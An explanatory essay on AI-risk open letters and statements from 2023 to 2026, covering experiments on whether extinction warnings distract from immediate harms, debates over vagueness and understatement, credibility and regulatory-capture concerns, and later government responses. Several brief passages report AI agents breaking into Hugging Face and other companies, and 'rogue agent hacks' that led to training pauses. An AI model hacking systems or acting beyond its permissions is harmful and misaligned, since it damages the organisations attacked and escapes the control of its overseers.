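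One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group.

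| Rating | First test | Repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction warnings distracted people, the last three rows should be negative, but only one figure in them is. That fall of 0.42 points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger repeat. The only changes that clearly passed the threshold were the two increases in the first row and the first increase in the second row. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

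The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, that a frightening headline makes readers care less about bias or job losses. We can't tell from them whether years of such headlines have a different effect, or whether extinction warnings influence the people who set budgets and agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this last point about institutions and discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

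Showing that institutions have been distracted would take several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these distract from current harms. Both steps are doubtful, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment in AI need not reduce attention to its harms.

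Gary Marcus still thinks the distraction is real. He signed the pause letter in 2023, but in September 2026 he rejected a former AI company employee's warning that humanity might not survive another five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse.

Drafters also have a practical reason to mention nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

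### Whether the letters understate the danger

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asking for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), first published in TIME, he said that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. The drafters had written about AI that competes with humans, but he feared what would follow once AI became much more intelligent than people.

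Yudkowsky wanted to shut down large training runs everywhere, and thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them. No politician would consider that just to avoid propaganda and unemployment. Yudkowsky believed politicians would consider it only if they understood that their own children would otherwise die, so he thought a milder description of the danger made the necessary policy impossible to defend.

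This is a strong reason for Yudkowsky not to sign, but it isn't a reason for everyone. Whether a letter understates the danger depends on how large the danger is. To a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the letter was incomplete, but adding Yudkowsky's near-certainty would have made it false.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about existential risk than the pacing statement is. He still praised its organisers for not spelling out the full threat, because he thought they would have lost signatories if they had said more.

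Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, was less forgiving of the pacing statement, which opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe experts disagreeing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He also disliked the references to security measures and oversight, because they make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means.

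He proposed saying instead that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi preferred that wording and agreed that "may" was enough of a hedge, but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories.

Readers don't see what the drafters gave up in this bargain. An official who reads about strengthening oversight could set up a small monitoring office and think the signatories had got what they wanted. The pacing statement limits this problem by warning of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to control it. It doesn't describe what might happen next, but Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, did so when he wrote of "a deadly race" in which people must coordinate "to survive".

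### Whether short statements are too vague

The extinction statement is vague about both the danger and the response. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own, although a person using AI maliciously might become dangerous much sooner. The policymaker who thought the statement could be a request for research funding also noted that it did not clearly support international cooperation to stop rogue actors from building a lethal superintelligence. A "global priority" could mean a few more research grants or a large part of every government's budget.

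The statement is vague, but it could still be wrong. If the chance of extinction were negligible, or if nothing people did could reduce it, extinction risk would not deserve to be a global priority. LeCun therefore has a real disagreement with the signatories. The vagueness is a bigger problem when someone cites the statement to support a particular law, because the signatories never agreed on one.

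The superintelligence statement has a more serious problem: it calls for a prohibition without explaining how it would work. Dean Ball argued that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", and feared that enforcing it would require a global body with almost unchecked power. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi) covers the argument that followed. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out the plans later. Tegmark added that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

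Tegmark's comparison works for the statement's principle but not for its consequences, on which even careful readers disagreed. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had called for never building superintelligence. The condition that scientists must first agree it is safe worried him, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that the drafters added that condition to win over people like Ball. thezvi, who also signed, thought that if superintelligence was still several years away, as the loudest critics believed, any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime. The statement's text does not settle whether Ball or thezvi is right about the effect on current research.

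## What signing does to credibility and to policy

A researcher who thinks a statement is accurate still has to consider the effects of signing it. Signing could make people trust scientists less, and governments could ignore the statement.

### Experiments on scientists who take a public position

Credibility can mean trust in the signer, trust in the signer's field, or belief in the claim itself, and one can change without the others. A reader might still trust Bengio after reading the extinction statement but think he is wrong about extinction. Another might believe the statement but trust AI researchers less because they are building the technology they warn about.

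In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how advocacy affects trust in a scientist and in his field. Over 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, a team member explained in The Conversation. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain scientific finding to a call for a particular policy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported that five of them did no harm to the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The sixth, which favoured building more nuclear power plants, lowered trust in Wilson but not in climate scientists generally. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants didn't harm his credibility, so backing a specific policy wasn't enough by itself to do so.

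These findings are fairly reassuring for someone considering signing the extinction statement, which names a priority but no policy, but less so for the pause letter, because trust may depend on whether the audience likes the policy. Wilson also differed from many AI signatories. He spoke in his own words and had nothing to sell, whereas signatories of the pause letter endorsed someone else's text alongside Elon Musk. Participants judged one post by a stranger, which is little evidence of how people will judge a researcher who faces questions about a signature for years. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the findings in a commentary, but *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes his warning that scientists should not take them as a "green light" to speak without considering the repercussions.

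A second experiment had a much worse result for the scientists. The economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang tested how voters reacted to the journal Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for US president. He showed it to 2,000 voters and compared them with 2,000 controls, according to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023). Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted Nature much less. They also became less likely to read public health information attributed to the journal, as *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* reports. Their trust in US scientists also fell, but considerably less, according to a summary in Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin's *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and Zhang found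 little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

Unlike an election endorsement, a warning about AI need not be partisan. The organisers of the superintelligence statement recruited both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, which made it hard to mistake for one party's work. But if support for slowing AI becomes a partisan position, Zhang's result will apply much more closely. That could happen, since Donald Trump opposed AI regulation for most of 2026. Zhang's result is also about an institution, and a university or scientific society that signs as a body resembles Nature more than a single professor does.

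Individuals can also lose credibility by being partisan. In other online experiments, 3,700 Americans rated profiles of invented academics and found the politically neutral ones most credible. The stronger an academic's political posts, in either direction, the less credible people found both the academic and their research.

None of these experiments involved AI or a joint letter, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that being partisan or backing an unpopular remedy poses a much greater risk to credibility than merely expressing concern.

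### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics accuse signatories who work for AI companies of advertising, because warning that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Critics also accuse these signatories of seeking regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. An expensive licence, for instance, might put a start-up out of business but only inconvenience OpenAI. Two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, Altman had told a US Senate committee that he favoured licensing the most capable models.

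Defenders of the extinction statement reply that most of its early signatories were academics, who had no AI products to sell. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole list as marketing, but it doesn't clear the executives of that charge, and their names attracted much of the press coverage.

That answer doesn't apply to the pacing statement, because its signatories were company employees. O'Callahan, the Google engineer, could vouch for the sincerity of the signatories he knew, but he can't know most of the people on the list. Sincere people can also favour rules that happen to suit their employers.

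The signatories' rivalries are better evidence against the advertising charge. In *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that agreement across an industry with "many bitter rivalries" was a warning to take seriously. A company that only wanted to promote its models would have little reason to join its competitors in a warning. The timing was also bad for advertising, because few businesses want to buy an agent that breaks into other companies.

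Rivals can still share an interest in keeping newcomers out, so their agreement is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture. A slowdown that applied to everyone might even keep the leaders ahead. Amodei addressed this concern in August 2026, writing that good rules would "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies" and leave room for models whose weights anyone can download. Fortune (2026) reported that he also supported a body like FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, so a critic worried about capture would want to know who would control an AI version.

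An insider's signature can carry more information than an outsider's. For example, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research system, which no outside academic could have examined. But insiders often own shares in their employer, and this conflict of interest can cancel the advantage, as the invented figures below illustrate. In the last row, a fifth of insiders sign for commercial reasons whatever they believe, and the rest behave like the insiders in the row above.

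| | Signs if the danger is serious | Signs if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Insider with no commercial motive | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Insider, if a fifth sign for commercial reasons | 52% | 23% | 2.2 |

The higher the ratio, the more a signature should change a reader's mind. A signature from an insider with no commercial motive is much stronger evidence than one from the academic, because better-informed people raise fewer false alarms. But if a fifth of insiders would sign regardless of the risk, an insider's signature is weaker evidence than an academic's.

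Commercial interest can also discourage signing. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI in the summer of 2026, so many employees stood to lose money from a slowdown. A signature from someone who would lose by it is unusually good evidence of sincere concern. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, wrote in a comment reproduced by thezvi that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

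### What followed the first three statements

No AI company paused after the letter of March 2023. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a concession to the signatories. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, a requirement similar to the letter's request to track large amounts of computing power. Policy researchers had been discussing such measures anyway. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

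Government action followed the extinction statement more quickly. Eight days after the statement appeared, the British government announced the first global summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before all three signed. The statement probably didn't give Sunak the idea, but it may have made it easier for him to act in public on what he had heard in private.

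After the superintelligence statement of October 2025, no government imposed the prohibition, and companies kept working towards automated AI research.

### What followed the pacing statement

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the pacing statement within hours, but its signatories are very unlikely to have persuaded them so quickly. OpenAI had helped word the statement. According to Axios, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier.

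The US government was also already moving toward regulation. Two weeks before the statement appeared, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that fears about hacking had twice forced the administration to improvise regulation that summer, and that officials privately thought a completely hands-off approach was untenable. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Anything the government did in August could have resulted from that disclosure, private lobbying, plans made before the summer, or the signatories' statement.

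On 4 August, a week after the statement, leading AI companies met at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. The statement does not appear to have prompted the framework, since Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had ordered officials to write it in June, before the statement appeared. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, which displeased smaller AI companies. Their complaint gives some support to the charge of regulatory capture, but it is more about the government's private dealings with large companies than about the people who signed.

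As of early December 2026, the government was not known to have answered the signatories directly. In September, Trump said he would leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). At the end of that month, he and the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei said at the same event that people were still discussing how to address the risks.

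On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated aims, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), are to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and do not include slowing AI development.

The government came closer to the request in its talks with China. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, his administration had tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

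An incident channel would help two governments coordinate a slowdown, because each would need to hear quickly about the other's accidents. But neither government has announced a way to verify or carry out a slowdown, and those were the tools the signatories wanted.

The statement's influence is easiest to trace in policy proposals. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and three colleagues say the statement prompted them to spend most of a week on ideas for pacing AI development. They suggest that America could begin with rules for its own companies and seek an international agreement later. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the American and Chinese governments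 to discuss the idea, using the signatories' phrase.

In Congress, the break-in seems to have mattered more. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language about containing AI systems to a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked his proposal to the Hugging Face incident. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still far from agreement in mid-September.

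The pauses closest to the one proposed in 2023 also followed security failures. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic in September.

One commenter on thezvi's post doubted from the start that the pacing statement would change US policy. He thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, and cited the 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive. Almost all of them signed, they threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The signatories of the pacing statement threatened nothing, and their managers already agreed with them. On the evidence up to December 2026 his doubts look reasonable, though four months is a short time to judge a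 request for international mechanisms.

### Other ways to speak

Signing takes a few minutes, and the drawbacks for the signer are mostly social. One OpenAI employee who signed the pacing statement told his followers, some of whom want AI to develop faster, that he knew it "won't sit right with everyone". Others signed anonymously, including employees of two companies that had endorsed the text. A tenured professor probably has less to lose by signing than any of these employees.

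Researchers who disagree with a statement can sign a different one. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter in which more than 1,300 signatories called AI a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat. Signing it required about as much of them as signing the extinction statement would have, and it made their disagreement visible, which staying off a list could not do. But a counter-letter is as hard to interpret as any other list of names. It can also exaggerate a disagreement, because many people who fear extinction from AI also expect great benefits if things go well.

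Co-writing a paper takes far more work than signing a statement. In September 2026, a group of researchers published a paper about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI cause extremely rapid progress. Researchers who write a paper can set out their assumptions, give probabilities and say where they disagree, none of which fits in a sentence that a thousand people will sign. They also expose themselves to more precise criticism, because a reader can find the step that fails. Even a quick policy essay has some of these advantages. Lifland and colleagues, for example, called their proposals tentative and less polished than their earlier work. However, more people will read a list of signatures than a paper or an essay.

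Resigning requires the greatest sacrifice. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, the month he signed the extinction statement, and said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He was 75 and already famous, but a mid-career researcher who leaves may give up a large salary, colleagues, access to the most capable models and any chance of changing the company from inside.

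Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's employees could not have made that criticism of the companies by signing a statement both companies endorsed. His resignation is also much better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because few people would quit a job at an AI company to advertise its products. It is weaker evidence that he is right, since he could be sincere but mistaken, and his inside knowledge of Anthropic will become more dated each month.
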